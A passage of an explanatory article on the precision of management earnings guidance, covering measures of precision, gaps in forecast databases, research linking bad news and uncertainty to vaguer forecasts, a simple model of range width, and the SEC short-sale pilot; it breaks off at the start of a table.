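# Precision of management earnings guidance as evidence on avoiding falsifiable targets

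## What earnings guidance is and how its precision is measured

Earnings guidance is a listed company's public forecast of its future results, most often its profit or sales. In the United States it is voluntary. Managers who give guidance choose which figure to forecast, for what period, and how precisely. They can give a single number, a range, a minimum or maximum, or a statement with no number. Some months later the company publishes its actual results, and anyone can compare the two. Accounting researchers have collected many thousands of these pairs, which makes guidance an unusually full record of how organisations behave when they set targets that outsiders can check. The record is also relevant to other published goals, such as the safety goals of AI companies, where outcomes are much harder to check.

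### From forecast to result

Companies have issued earnings guidance since at least the 1960s. According to Miller's (2009) research review, *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?*, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considered making such forecasts compulsory in the early 1970s. Forecasting never became a general requirement, and companies could still choose what to forecast.

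Most studies deal with earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares, but companies now forecast sales more often. In a 2021 survey of managers, reported in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023), 64.4% of the companies that gave guidance forecast their sales, 47.0% their capital spending and 46.3% some version of EPS. Most gave guidance for a full year (81.2%), while 43.6% gave it for a quarter and 30.2% for several years.

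Companies usually issue the forecast when they announce the previous period's results. This practice is fairly recent. *Assessing methods of identifying management forecasts* (Chuk, Matsumoto and Miller, 2013) found that 20% of the press releases containing a forecast also announced earnings in 1997, compared with 71% in 2007. A company whose year ends in December might report last year's profit in February, forecast this year's in the same release, revise the forecast each quarter, and learn the following February whether it was right. *The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play* (Choi, Myers and colleagues, 2010) used a sample of annual forecasts in which the median forecast came 210 days before the end of the year it covered.

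Investors and analysts use earnings guidance to revise their own estimates. Analysts at brokerage firms publish earnings forecasts for the companies they follow, and the mean or median forecast for a company is the consensus. If the consensus is $2.10 a share and the company guides to $2.00, the forecast surprise is minus ten cents, and both the consensus and the share price are likely to fall. Miller reports that prices respond to both good and bad news, and even to forecasts that confirm existing market expectations. One company's forecast can also move the share prices of others in its industry.

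Guidance therefore gives investors another figure to compare the eventual result with. In *Exceeds First Quarter Earnings Per Share Guidance* (2023), Bath & Body Works reported quarterly EPS of $0.35, down 45% from $0.64 a year earlier. The company could still present this as a success in the headline because its guidance had been lower than $0.35.

The US safe harbour of 1995, now *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the people responsible knew it was false or misleading. Regulation FD, which the SEC (2000) brought into force on 23 October 2000, ended private guidance to favoured analysts and investors. The SEC had complained that many companies were warning them of earnings results before telling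 the public.

The safe harbour excludes some forecasts, such as those made in an initial public offering, and applies only to private suits. It also creates no duty to update an outdated forecast. The statutory definition covers both a projection of EPS and a general statement about future economic performance, so on the face of the text, a company gains no extra protection by being vague. Any legal advantage of vagueness has to come from somewhere else, such as the difficulty of showing that a vague statement was wrong.

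### The forms of guidance and what each one risks

Researchers rank forecasts by form, from most to least precise. The examples below follow Choi and colleagues, and the last column gives the rank they assign to each form.

| Form | Example | Result that contradicts it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | EPS of $1.00 | Any other figure; $0.99 is already a miss | 2 |
| Range | EPS between $0.90 and $1.10 | Below $0.90 (a miss) or above $1.10 | 1 |
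| Open-ended, minimum | EPS of at least $0.50 | Below $0.50 | 0 |
| Open-ended, maximum | EPS of at most $1.50 | Above $1.50 | 0 |
| Qualitative | Earnings will be better next year | Earnings equal to this year's or lower | 0 |

A target is falsifiable if an observer can later say whether the company met it. The target must specify a quantity that will be measured, a date, and a boundary between success and failure. Point, range and open-ended forecasts of EPS all meet these conditions, but they differ in how many possible results would count as a miss. An open-ended forecast can be missed in only one direction. For example, only earnings above $1.50 can contradict a forecast of "at most $1.50", so even very low earnings would not count as a miss.

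The lowest category, guidance given only in words, includes statements that vary in how testable they are. "Earnings will be better next year" contains no number but can still be checked against this year's earnings. Choi and colleagues mention "we expect a loss" and "we may not meet expectations" as statements that a coder might classify either as words or as a maximum. Any profit would refute the first, but nothing could refute the second because it says "may". Guidance in words can even be fully precise. Chuk and colleagues point out that a company that expects earnings to meet analysts' current expectations has technically given a point estimate, since the reader can look up the consensus.

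Even a precise numerical forecast does not guarantee a clean test. Among the guiding companies in the survey by Call and colleagues, 25.8% forecast EPS under standard US accounting rules and 39.6% forecast an adjusted version, which leaves out items the company regards as unrepresentative. With an adjusted figure, the company has some influence over the reported result as well as the forecast.

Giving a range instead of a point lowers the risk of a miss without removing it. Suppose a manager expects EPS of $2.00 and believes the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five cents. The result then has about an even chance of falling short of a point forecast of $2.00. The chance of falling below a range is about 16% for $1.95 to $2.05 and about 2% for $1.90 to $2.10. Real companies miss their ranges more often than this example implies. Call and colleagues cite research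 in which results fell inside the company's initial range only about 30% of the time, with misses both above and below it.

A range is therefore not evasive in itself. If the manager with the bell curve in mind announces a flat $2.00, she hides how unsure she is, while a range tells investors more of what she knows. She would be evasive if she gave a range wider than her honest uncertainty, or a vague sentence when she had a usable number. Outsiders cannot see that uncertainty directly, so researchers have to infer it, and much of the dispute over what imprecise guidance means is about how well they can do so.

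A manager can also reduce the risk of a miss without giving up precision, by setting a cautious target. If the same manager forecast exactly $1.95, her risk of falling short would be about 16%, as with the ten-cent range, but her forecast would count as the most precise type. A study that looks only at the form of forecasts will therefore detect vague targets but miss cautious ones like this.

### Two measures of precision

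The rank in the table is the simpler of the two standard measures. It scores a point forecast 2, a range 1 and a forecast given only in words 0. Choi and colleagues also score open-ended forecasts 0, because telling them apart from forecasts in words depends so much on the coder's judgement. They report similar results when they keep the two types separate. Their statistical model for this measure uses only the order of the scores, so it does not assume that the difference between 2 and 1 is the same size as the difference between 1 and 0.

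What the rank cannot do is tell a narrow range from a wide one. EPS "between $0.90 and $1.10" and EPS "between $0.50 and $1.50" both score 1, although the second is five times as wide. The other measure is continuous and deals with width:

precision = −(upper bound − lower bound) ÷ share price

A point forecast has no width and scores 0, the maximum. A range of $1.95 to $2.05 on a $40 share is $0.10 wide. Dividing that width by the share price gives 0.0025, so the score is −0.0025. The $0.50 to $1.50 range on the same share would score −0.025. Choi and colleagues use the share price from two days before the forecast so that the market's reaction to the forecast doesn't affect the score.

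Dividing by the price makes ranges comparable across companies, since ten cents matters much less on a $400 share than on a $4 one. But it also means the score can change when the guidance doesn't. If the share falls from $40 to $20 and the company repeats its ten-cent range word for word, the score moves from −0.0025 to −0.005, even though the guidance is no vaguer. Comparisons of precision before and after a fall in the market need to account for this.

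The continuous measure has a larger gap, which is that it leaves out the least precise forecasts. "Earnings will be better next year" has no upper or lower bound, so the formula gives no score, and studies that use this measure drop such forecasts. Each measure thus misses something that matters for a study of vagueness. The two are also only modestly correlated, at 0.34 in the data of Choi and colleagues.

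A forecast's precision is fixed when the company issues it, whereas its accuracy depends on what the company later earns. A company that forecasts $2.00 and earns $1.80 was precise but inaccurate. One that forecasts $1.50 to $2.50 and earns $2.00 was imprecise, but its forecast error is zero by the usual method, which treats the midpoint of a range as the forecast. A high hit rate, meaning that results usually land inside the range, can come from good forecasting or from wide ranges.

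Managers also vary precision from one forecast to the next. In the sample of Choi and colleagues, 174 of the 379 companies with exactly two forecasts used a different form the second time. Over half of the companies with fifteen or more forecasts used points, ranges and words at different times. Because companies change form, researchers can examine what else was happening when a company became less precise.

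### From points to ranges

The typical form of guidance has changed greatly. The shares below come from the 16,872 annual EPS forecasts that Choi and colleagues took from First Call, a commercial database. "Words" again includes open-ended forecasts.

| Year | Forecasts | Point | Range | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 235 | 49.4% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| 1997 | 476 | 46.6% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 1999 | 1,038 | 32.8% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
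| 2001 | 2,428 | 22.5% | 66.1% | 11.4% |
| 2004 | 3,946 | 11.7% | 82.3% | 6.0% |

Point forecasts fell from about half of all forecasts to fewer than one in eight, while range forecasts rose from 42.1% to 82.3%. Roughly 80% of companies that give guidance still use ranges, according to research by Lu and Skinner that Call and colleagues cite.

The yearly shares give an average precision rank of 1.41 in 1995, 0.97 in 1999 and 1.06 in 2004. By this crude measure, forecasts were slightly more precise in 2004 than in 1999, so the decade does not show a steady retreat from commitment. Until 1999, verbal forecasts gained share, reaching more than a third of the total, while ranges lost share. After that, ranges displaced both verbal and point forecasts. Among forecasts with a usable number, however, points fell from 51% in 1999 to only 12% in 2004. The number of point forecasts still roughly quadrupled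 over the decade, from 116 to 462, while the number of ranges rose from 99 to 3,246.

The sharpest change came between 2000 and 2001, just after Regulation FD took effect. The number of forecasts more than doubled, and the share given as ranges rose from 39.3% to 66.1%. Plausibly, companies that had guided analysts in private now had to do so in public, and chose ranges to leave room for error. Choi and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits also encouraged ranges. Yearly shares cannot separate these causes from each other or from other changes in 2001.

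The rise in range forecasts after 1999 is better supported than anything the table shows for the mid-1990s. The 1995 figures rest on 235 forecasts, and First Call's collection was patchy until about 1998. When Chuk and colleagues compared the database with press releases they had gathered themselves, it contained 28% of the releases from 1997 and 56.5% of those from 1999, and coverage did not jump again between 1999 and 2001. The hand-gathered releases also confirm the shift towards numerical forecasts, as the share giving a specific dollar figure rose from 55% in 1997 to 92% in 2007.

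### What the databases leave out

As those comparisons suggest, the standard databases miss a lot of guidance, especially the vaguest guidance. To test First Call, Chuk and colleagues searched the newswires for forecasts from randomly chosen companies until they had 600 company-years with at least one forecast, which gave them 1,756 press releases. First Call had some forecast for 59% of the company-years and matching entries for 51% of the releases.

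First Call omitted some kinds of release more often than others. A release was about 53 percentage points more likely to be in the database if it contained an EPS forecast, and about 40 points more likely if it contained a specific dollar amount, other things equal. First Call's main business was collecting analysts' forecasts, so its staff had good reason to look for figures that customers could compare with those forecasts, and a dollar figure is easier to spot than a sentence about the outlook. Coverage was better for companies with many analysts and large institutional shareholders, and worse for loss-making companies. Chuk and colleagues advise against relying on First Call alone for any study of qualitative guidance.

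I/B/E/S, another database that researchers commonly use, has similar gaps. Call and colleagues found that 83.5% of the companies in their survey said they gave guidance, but I/B/E/S had guidance for only 58% of the surveyed companies. Part of this gap of about 25 points may come from a difference in definition, because the survey question also counted "aspirational goals, or targets". I/B/E/S had guidance for only 30% of all US-listed companies in the standard research files, but comparing that figure with the survey result exaggerates the gap, because the surveyed companies were larger and more closely followed than average.

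Mayew, Pinto and Wu (2026) made a much larger comparison in *On the Usefulness of Guidance Reports*. They extracted 1.735 million items of guidance from 2005–2021 reports on companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of large, mid-sized and small US companies. The I/B/E/S guidance file holds only numerical guidance, on 13 measures, and about 1.494 million of the items, or 86%, fall outside its coverage. LSEG, the data company behind both products, advertises 20 measures and says it also supplies qualitative guidance. The qualitative guidance probably exists in the underlying reports but never reaches the file that most researchers download.

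This is a problem for research on vagueness because a company that switches from a range to a cautious sentence may drop out of the data and look as if it has stopped giving guidance. Chuk and colleagues note that two research teams used First Call to identify companies that had stopped giving guidance, then found that some of them were still issuing forecasts. Even the companies that said they gave no guidance in the survey by Call and colleagues averaged six forward-looking sentences per earnings release, after boilerplate was removed. Bozanic, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements*, observe that disclosure research has often overlooked such statements, and that the decision to make them seems to differ a good deal from the decision to forecast earnings in numbers.

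The bias could run in either direction. If vaguely worded bad news tends to be missing, the data will understate the link between bad news and vagueness. But Chuk and colleagues also found that First Call was more likely to include releases that lowered the share price, which could push the estimate the other way. Comparisons between point and range forecasts are least affected, because both contain figures that a database can store. There is less evidence on companies that switch from figures to words, or from words to no guidance, and a missing database entry is weak evidence that a company gave no guidance.

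## Uncertainty and bad news in 16,872 forecasts, 1995 to 2004

Managers may give a vague forecast because they are unsure or because they do not want to commit themselves. Choi and colleagues looked for signs of both in 16,872 annual EPS forecasts. They found clear evidence that forecasts are less precise when the news is bad, and more mixed evidence that they are less precise when managers are less certain. Their data cannot fully separate the two reasons, partly because a company with bad news may also be harder to forecast.

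### The sample and the four hypotheses

First Call held 27,841 forecasts of annual EPS from 1995 to 2004. Choi and colleagues dropped 5,764 of them because the company had forecast more than one period on the same day, so nobody could tell which forecast had moved the share price. They dropped another 3,053 that had no analyst consensus or no reported result to compare with. After smaller exclusions for late dates and missing company data, 16,872 forecasts from 2,735 companies remained. About three-quarters date from 2001 or later, when First Call's entries were fairly reliable. Chuk and colleagues traced a sample of entries to their sources and found a press release for 96% of those made after Regulation FD.

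The four hypotheses come mainly from the threat of lawsuits. When a manager announces surprising news, investors may complain that the company should have disclosed it sooner. If the forecast is vague, investors cannot easily see how large the surprise is, and the share price may move less. Choi and colleagues therefore predicted that forecasts become less precise as the surprise grows, and that precision falls more steeply when the news is bad, because shareholders sue more often over bad news than good.

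A wrong forecast invites a different complaint, that the company misled investors. Vaguer forecasts are harder to call wrong, so Choi and colleagues predicted that precision falls as the manager's uncertainty grows, and that it falls more steeply when the company goes on to earn less than it forecast.

They measured surprise in two ways. The first was the gap between the company's forecast and the median analyst forecast, divided by the share price, using the midpoint if the company's forecast was a range. The second was the change in the share price over the three days around the forecast, adjusted for market movements. They estimated the manager's uncertainty from the size of the forecast error, also divided by the share price, assuming that managers whose forecasts were further off had known less.

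The basic regression is:

precision = b₀ + b₁·bad + b₂·surprise + b₃·(bad × surprise) + controls + ε

"Bad" equals 1 for bad news and 0 for good news, "surprise" is the absolute size of the surprise, and ε is the error term. For each unit of surprise, precision changes by b₂ when the news is good and by b₂ + b₃ when it is bad. If surprises make managers vaguer, b₂ is negative, and if bad surprises do so more strongly, b₃ is also negative.

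To test the predictions about uncertainty, Choi and colleagues added three terms:

b₄·error + b₅·over + b₆·(over × error)

"Over" equals 1 if the company's forecast exceeded its earnings. A negative b₄ means larger errors are associated with less precise forecasts, and a negative b₆ means this association is stronger when earnings fell short of the forecast.

The controls include the time left until year-end, the past volatility of the share price, the number of analysts, the company's size and the year of the forecast. They also include growth prospects, the concentration of share ownership, and the share of industry sales held by the five largest companies. The basic regression can use either the rank measure of precision or the width measure. The version with forecast errors can use only width, because calculating an error requires a number and a forecast in words doesn't give one.

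### How much bad news changes the forecast

The raw proportions depend heavily on how one decides whether news is good or bad.

| Measure of news | News | Forecasts | Point | Range | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price reaction | Good | 8,354 | 22.8% | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Share price reaction | Bad | 8,518 | 21.4% | 65.7% | 12.9% |
| Gap from analysts' median | Good | 9,489 | 28.7% | 71.3% | n/a |
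| Gap from analysts' median | Bad | 5,342 | 18.7% | 81.3% | n/a |

Managers hardly seem to treat good and bad news differently when the news is measured by the share price response. When it is measured by the gap between managers' and analysts' forecasts, point forecasts are ten percentage points less common for bad news than for good. This second measure requires a number, so it leaves out forecasts made in words. Choi and colleagues regard it as the cleaner measure because share prices also respond to other things, such as the previous period's results in the same release.

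The ten-point gap may slightly overstate the effect of bad news. The "good" group includes forecasts that exactly match the consensus, and a company that confirms the consensus has in effect given a point forecast. Part of the gap could therefore reflect whether companies had any news, rather than whether the news was bad.

In the raw figures, the odds of a point forecast rather than a range are 43% lower when the news is bad. They are 48% lower in the regression that controls for the size of the surprise, the time to year-end, the calendar year and other variables. So the difference can't be explained by bad news arriving in years when ranges were popular, or earlier in the financial year, when less was known.

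The effect on width is statistically clear but small in money terms. When surprise is measured by the analyst gap, the estimates imply that each extra dollar of surprise adds about 3 cents to the width of the range for good news and 6.7 cents for bad news. Bad news of any size adds a further 0.028% of the share price, or about a cent on a $40 share. A company with a $40 share that guided ten cents below the consensus would therefore use a range only about a cent and a half wider than one that guided ten cents above it. These averages count a point forecast as a range of zero width. They also come from a straight line fitted to very uneven data, in which the median surprise was 0.3% of the share price but one in twenty exceeded 11%. Choi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the size of each surprise with its rank, which limits the influence of extreme values.

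The claim that precision responds more steeply to bad surprises than to good ones is less well supported than the claim that precision simply differs between good and bad news. The width of a range does respond more than twice as steeply to bad surprises. For the choice between a point and a range, the result depends on how surprise is measured. When it is measured by the share price reaction, nearly the whole effect of surprise comes from bad news. When it is measured by the analyst gap, the coefficient on surprise is −1.445 for good news and −1.688 for bad, and adding the term for this difference raises the model's overall fit statistic only from 1,760.85 to 1,760.89. Choi and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 5% level, but they use a one-sided test, which halves the usual p-value.

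Bad news and surprise also leave most of the variation in forecast width unexplained. The regressions that use the analyst gap explain about 18% of it, and those that use the share price reaction explain about 8%. Both figures include the contribution of all the controls.

### The weaker result on uncertainty

According to the paper's abstract, precision falls as forecast error grows, but the regressions behind this finding give conflicting results. The table shows their coefficients as cents of extra width per extra dollar of forecast error.

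| Measure of surprise in the regression | Company earned more than forecast | Company earned less than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share price reaction | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Gap from analysts' median | 0.02 (not significant) | 5.1 |
| None | 1.9 | 9.9 |

When the regression measures surprise by the share price reaction, larger errors go with wider ranges, both for companies that beat their forecast and for those that fell short. When it uses the analyst gap instead, the link holds only for companies that fell short, and it is not significant in the simpler version that treats both kinds of error alike.

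Choi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to overlap between the variables. The forecast error has a correlation of 0.75 with the analyst gap but only 0.08 with the share price reaction. A regression measures what each variable explains beyond the others, so two closely correlated variables leave little for either to explain alone. When Choi and colleagues removed the surprise terms, the error became highly significant again. This shows that the overlap matters, but not that uncertainty is the cause, because a regression without the surprise terms attributes all the shared explanatory power to the error.

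A volatile business is hard for both analysts and managers to predict, so it will produce both large surprises and large errors. The size of the surprise may therefore partly measure uncertainty. In *The Effect of Macro Information Environment Change*, Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2006) rank forecasts by the size of their gap from analysts' median, which is almost the same variable, and call it "a proxy for the variability of expected earnings". Choi and colleagues instead interpret the size of the surprise as the amount of news, which brings the threat of a lawsuit.

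Width, analyst gap and forecast error are all divided by the same share price, which may add to the overlap. If two companies each give a ten-cent range and miss the midpoint by ten cents, but one has a $4 share and the other a $40 share, the company with the $4 share will score as ten times vaguer and ten times less accurate, although the two behaved identically. This scaling alone could produce some of the association between width and error. It does not affect the finding that point forecasts are rarer when news is bad, since neither the form of a forecast nor the sign of its news depends on the share price.

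The result for companies that fell short is the most consistent of the findings on uncertainty, but it also needs careful interpretation. A manager choosing a range does not know whether the company will end up above or below it, so she can respond at most to the risk of a shortfall. Choi and colleagues think managers who sensed that risk widened their ranges to limit their legal exposure. The companies that fell short may also have been those with the most uncertain years ahead.

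### What the earlier studies found and missed

Before this study, most researchers had found no firm link between bad news and vagueness. Baginski and Hassell (1997), in *Determinants of Management Forecast Precision*, used 922 annual forecasts from 1983 to 1986 and found no significant link between precision and the direction of the share price reaction. Bamber and Cheon (1998), in *Discretionary management earnings forecast disclosures*, studied the years 1981 to 1991. According to Choi and colleagues, Bamber and Cheon found weak evidence that bad news was disclosed less precisely, but it was no longer significant once they allowed for repeated forecasts by the same companies. The exception was Douglas Skinner, who found in a 1994 study of 374 disclosures by 93 NASDAQ-listed companies that good news was disclosed more precisely.

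Choi and colleagues attribute their clearer result to a larger sample and to a period in which managers worried more about lawsuits. How news was measured probably mattered as much. By the share price measure, point forecasts made up 22.8% of good-news forecasts and 21.4% of bad-news forecasts. A sample of 922 could not have detected a difference that small, because the standard error would have been about 2.7 percentage points, but a difference of ten percentage points would have been detectable.

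The 2006 paper by Baginski and colleagues supports this explanation. They re-estimated the 1997 model on 2,437 quarterly and annual forecasts from 1983 to 1986 and 1993 to 1996, excluding forecasts in words. They classified the news by comparing it with analysts' forecasts where these existed. Among the 1,381 forecasts by companies that analysts followed, good news raised the odds of a more precise form by 77%. The link between good news and precision therefore appeared in a much smaller sample, mostly from before the 1995 safe harbour.

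For the other 1,056 forecasts, by companies without analysts, good news made no significant difference to precision. Only the time to the end of the period had a significant effect in the expected direction. Bigger surprises, measured here from the previous year's earnings, clearly went with more precise forecasts, the opposite of what was expected. Perhaps managers are vague about bad news mainly when there is a published consensus to fall short of, or perhaps last year's earnings are a poor guide to what investors expected. Choi and colleagues' study cannot help decide between these explanations, because it included only forecasts that had a consensus to compare with.

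Their larger sample also gave them a chance to check the other influences that the two older studies had reported.

| Influence | Earlier finding | Finding for 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time to the result | Less precise | Less precise among points and ranges; no link when forecasts in words are included |
| More variable earnings | Less precise | Wider ranges, but no clear effect on the form chosen |
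| More analysts | More precise | More precise overall, but no clear effect on the choice between a point and a range |
| Larger company | Less precise | More precise among points and ranges |
| Concentrated industry | Less precise | No link |
| Later year | More precise | Less precise |

Bamber and Cheon found that forecasts were less precise in concentrated industries. This is plausible because, where a few companies dominate a market, rivals can learn something useful from a precise forecast, so managers have a commercial reason to be vague. Choi and colleagues found no such pattern. Bamber and Cheon had required at least eight years of analysts' ratings of each company's disclosure, so their sample probably contained larger companies. The two studies also found opposite time trends, which is easier to accept because their samples cover different decades. Baginski and colleagues, like Bamber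 and Cheon, found that forecasts were more precise in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s, and the move from points to ranges came later.

The result on variable earnings bears most directly on uncertainty. Choi and colleagues measured the variability of earnings by how much the share price had moved in the preceding months for reasons unrelated to the market. In a regression that left out the size of the surprise, companies with steadier shares gave more precise forms of forecast. When the size of the surprise was included, that link faded, and variability was related only to the width of ranges. This would be expected if the size of the surprise already captured some of the uncertainty.

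### Why the same range can be honest or evasive

Suppose two companies each forecast EPS between $1.80 and $2.20. One manager has no idea where in that range earnings will fall, while the other is fairly confident of $1.85 and hopes investors will settle on the midpoint of $2.00. Both companies then report $1.85. Investors, and even a researcher with the full database, see the same range and the same result from each.

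The forecast error was meant to show how much the manager had known, but it also reflects luck. Each result is one draw from all the results the manager thought possible. If her uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten cents, her forecast will still fall within two cents of the result about one time in six, and she will look well informed in the data. A fire or a lost customer can also cause a large error for a manager who had good reason to be confident. Luck averages out over thousands of forecasts, but it adds noise to the measured link between uncertainty and precision and tends to make that link look weaker than it is.

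The midpoint also may not be what the manager expected. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, examined quarterly range forecasts from 1996 to 2010. Earnings were above the top of the range 41.4% of the time, exactly at the top 16.2% of the time, and below the top 42.4% of the time. Because the typical outcome was at the top of the range, they infer that managers expected earnings close to the top and set the rest of the range lower to make the forecast easier to beat. This pattern comes from 2002 to 2010, whereas the typical outcome from 1996 to 2001 was at the midpoint.

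Cautious forecasting could link wider ranges to larger errors without any difference in uncertainty, but it can't explain the strongest link Choi and colleagues found, which was for earnings below the forecast. If a manager expects earnings at the top of her range, the midpoint is five cents too low for a ten-cent range and ten cents too low for a twenty-cent range, even if she is equally sure of both. Caution of this kind leads to earnings above the forecast. The annual forecasts in the sample also erred slightly towards optimism, exceeding reported earnings 54% of the time.

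Managers can also influence the earnings they forecast, so Baginski and colleagues warn against reading accuracy in isolation. A manager who has publicly forecast $2.00 has more incentive to adjust the accounts to gain an extra cent of profit than one who forecast $1.80 to $2.20. Her error will be small partly because her forecast was precise, which is the reverse of the causal direction assumed in the regression.

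Bad news raises a similar difficulty. A company that has just lost a large customer will lower its forecast and find the coming year harder to predict, so an honest manager will give a wider range. The control for share price volatility cannot fully capture this added uncertainty, because its measurement period ends 31 trading days before the forecast and may miss the event that brought the bad news.

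Both readings have independent support. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) found over eleven years of forecasts that companies with more uncertain earnings were more likely to choose ranges, as honest managers would. In *Spin Doctors*, an experimental study of vague disclosure, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) start from the premise that people often use vagueness to disguise unfavourable news. Choi and colleagues quote a 2005 survey in which some finance chiefs admitted that they "do not mind 'fuzziness'" in announcing bad news. Choi and colleagues fairly conclude that their own results are consistent with managers acting strategically, but the results are also consistent with a good deal of honest uncertainty.

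Comparisons in which the penalty differs are more informative about motive. Choi and colleagues cite a 2002 study that compared the United States with Canada, where shareholders are less likely to sue. The US companies gave less precise forecasts, even though they forecast over shorter periods, which should have made precision easier. However, the countries differ in many other ways. Evidence from within the United States gives the lawsuit explanation less support. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which may have increased managers' worries about liability, forecasts became less precise overall, but the link between bad news and vagueness did not grow significantly stronger. If fear of lawsuits caused that link, one might have expected it to strengthen. A better test would make bad news more damaging for randomly chosen companies without changing their uncertainty, as a regulatory pilot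 later came close to doing.

### A small model of the width decision

A simple calculation, made for illustration and not taken from any of the studies, shows how uncertainty and penalties can lead to the same range.

A manager expects a certain EPS and centres her range on it. She chooses the half-width w, the distance from the centre to either bound. Every dollar of half-width costs her c, because investors dislike vagueness. If the result falls below the lower bound, she pays a penalty L. Her uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the chance of a miss is Φ(−w/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. She minimises:

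total cost = c·w + L·Φ(−w/σ)

Widening the range by a little costs c for each unit of width and saves L times the reduction in the chance of a miss. She stops where the two are equal, which gives:

w* = σ·√(2·ln(L ÷ (c·σ·√(2π))))

This holds when L is greater than c·σ·√(2π). Otherwise, even a narrow range hurts her more than it helps, so she gives a point forecast.

Take c = 1, measure everything in the same units, and start from a penalty of 1 and an uncertainty of ten cents.

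| Case | σ | L | Half-width w* | Chance of a miss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 1 | 0.166 | 4.8% | 0.214 |
| Penalty doubled | 0.10 | 2 | 0.204 | 2.1% | 0.245 |
| Uncertainty doubled | 0.20 | 1 | 0.235 | 12.0% | 0.355 |

If she expects $2.00, her initial range runs from about $1.83 to $2.17. Doubling either the penalty or the uncertainty widens it, but the two changes affect her differently when she can also say nothing. Suppose silence gives her a loss of 0.30, because investors distrust companies that give no guidance. Her loss from giving guidance is only 0.245 if the penalty doubles, so she keeps forecasting with a wider range, but it is 0.355 if the uncertainty doubles, so she stops.

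Starting from the first row, uncertainty has to rise by only about 57% before a manager does better by staying silent, whereas the penalty has to rise almost ninefold. When the penalty is heavy but she knows roughly where the result will fall, she can protect herself by widening her range slightly. When she doesn't know, she has to widen it a lot, and she still misses more often.

The model also reproduces the problem with the two $1.80 to $2.20 forecasts. A manager with an uncertainty of 0.142 and a penalty of 1 chooses a half-width of 0.204, the same as the manager in the second row, who knows more but fears a miss more. Investors could not distinguish the two from a single forecast. Over many forecasts, the first would miss about 7.5% of the time and the second about 2.1%, so their records would eventually differ if neither had shifted the centre of the range and conditions stayed the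 same.

As uncertainty rises, the half-width grows to about 0.24 and then shrinks, because once results are widely scattered, an extra cent of width covers few of them. Above an uncertainty of about 0.40, widening the range no longer reduces the expected penalty, and the model returns a point forecast. That forecast has an even chance of a miss and an expected penalty of 0.50, so the manager would issue it only if the penalty for silence were higher. If that penalty were 0.30, she would have stopped guiding at an uncertainty of about 0.16. Some real companies do give precise forecasts when they are very unsure, but seemingly to persuade investors, a motive the model does not include.

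The model's most serious omission is that the manager cannot set a cautious target by lowering the centre of the range, as the managers studied by Ciconte and colleagues appear to have done. Bad news can matter only by raising L or σ, and the forecast data leave that question open. The penalty is the same for a miss of one cent as for a miss of a dollar, and the manager cannot give a minimum or a forecast in words.

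Investors in the model are also passive. They penalize vagueness equally whether the business is steady or chaotic, although real investors would probably forgive a wide range more readily in a chaotic one. They also apply a fixed penalty for silence, whatever other companies are doing. When a shock hits many companies at once, as in 2020 and 2025, many managers withdraw their guidance together, and the penalty for silence may be much smaller than 0.30.

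## A randomised test of what happens when bad news costs more

From 2005 to 2007, the SEC ran an experiment that lifted a restriction on short selling for about a third of the companies in a broad US share index, chosen effectively at random. The experiment also happened to test whether managers become vaguer when bad news hurts them more. Li and Zhang (2014), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, found that these companies then forecast bad news less precisely than the others did. This is better evidence of motive than a correlation, but later research gives reasons to doubt the finding and to doubt that the restriction mattered much.

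### The pilot and the cost of bad news

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. This lets people who think a share is overpriced act on that view without owning any. US rules had long restricted short sales while a share's price was falling. On the New York Stock Exchange, the "uptick rule" barred short sales below the price of the last trade. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research in which the last trade was at $28.05 and the best bid is now $28.00. An ordinary seller can accept $28.00 at once, but a short seller has to wait for a buyer at $28.05. Nasdaq had a weaker version of the rule.

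Without these price tests, pessimists can sell as soon as bad news comes out. Theorists disagree about whether such restrictions keep prices too high or only slow their fall, but either way, lifting them should make prices drop faster on bad news. A manager who announces disappointing earnings then risks a larger fall in the share price that day. Earlier research had found that share prices react more strongly to precise forecasts than to vague ones, so she might limit the fall by giving a wider range.

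The SEC started from the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest listed US companies. It ranked the shares on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one. It published the list of 986 pilot companies on 28 July 2004, lifted the price tests for them on 2 May 2005, and abolished the tests for all companies in July 2007.

The correlations in the 1995–2004 forecasts could not show whether bad news made managers evasive or just less certain. A company's place on the SEC's pilot list, however, is unrelated to how well its managers can foresee earnings. In the width model, the pilot should therefore raise the penalty and leave uncertainty unchanged. If pilot companies became vaguer than the rest, the likely explanation is either the greater penalty for bad news or chance.

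The pilot increased the penalty for bad news in general, not specifically for missing a forecast. A manager who widens her forecast range may mainly want to obscure how bad the current news is. But earnings below the forecast are also bad news when reported, so a wider range could protect her then too.

### Comparing the changes in the two groups

Li and Zhang used only point and range forecasts of quarterly EPS from First Call, covering eight quarters before the pilot began and eight quarters after. The sample contained 3,130 forecasts by 346 pilot companies and 6,175 by 711 control companies, for which the price tests stayed in place. Of these 9,305 forecasts, 5,177 were below the analysts' consensus and so counted as bad news.

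Li and Zhang used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change among control companies from the change among pilot companies. Comparing only pilot companies before and after May 2005 would also pick up anything else that changed at the time. The table shows the calculation for the average width of all forecasts, good news and bad, converted to cents on a $40 share.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
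|---|---|---|---|
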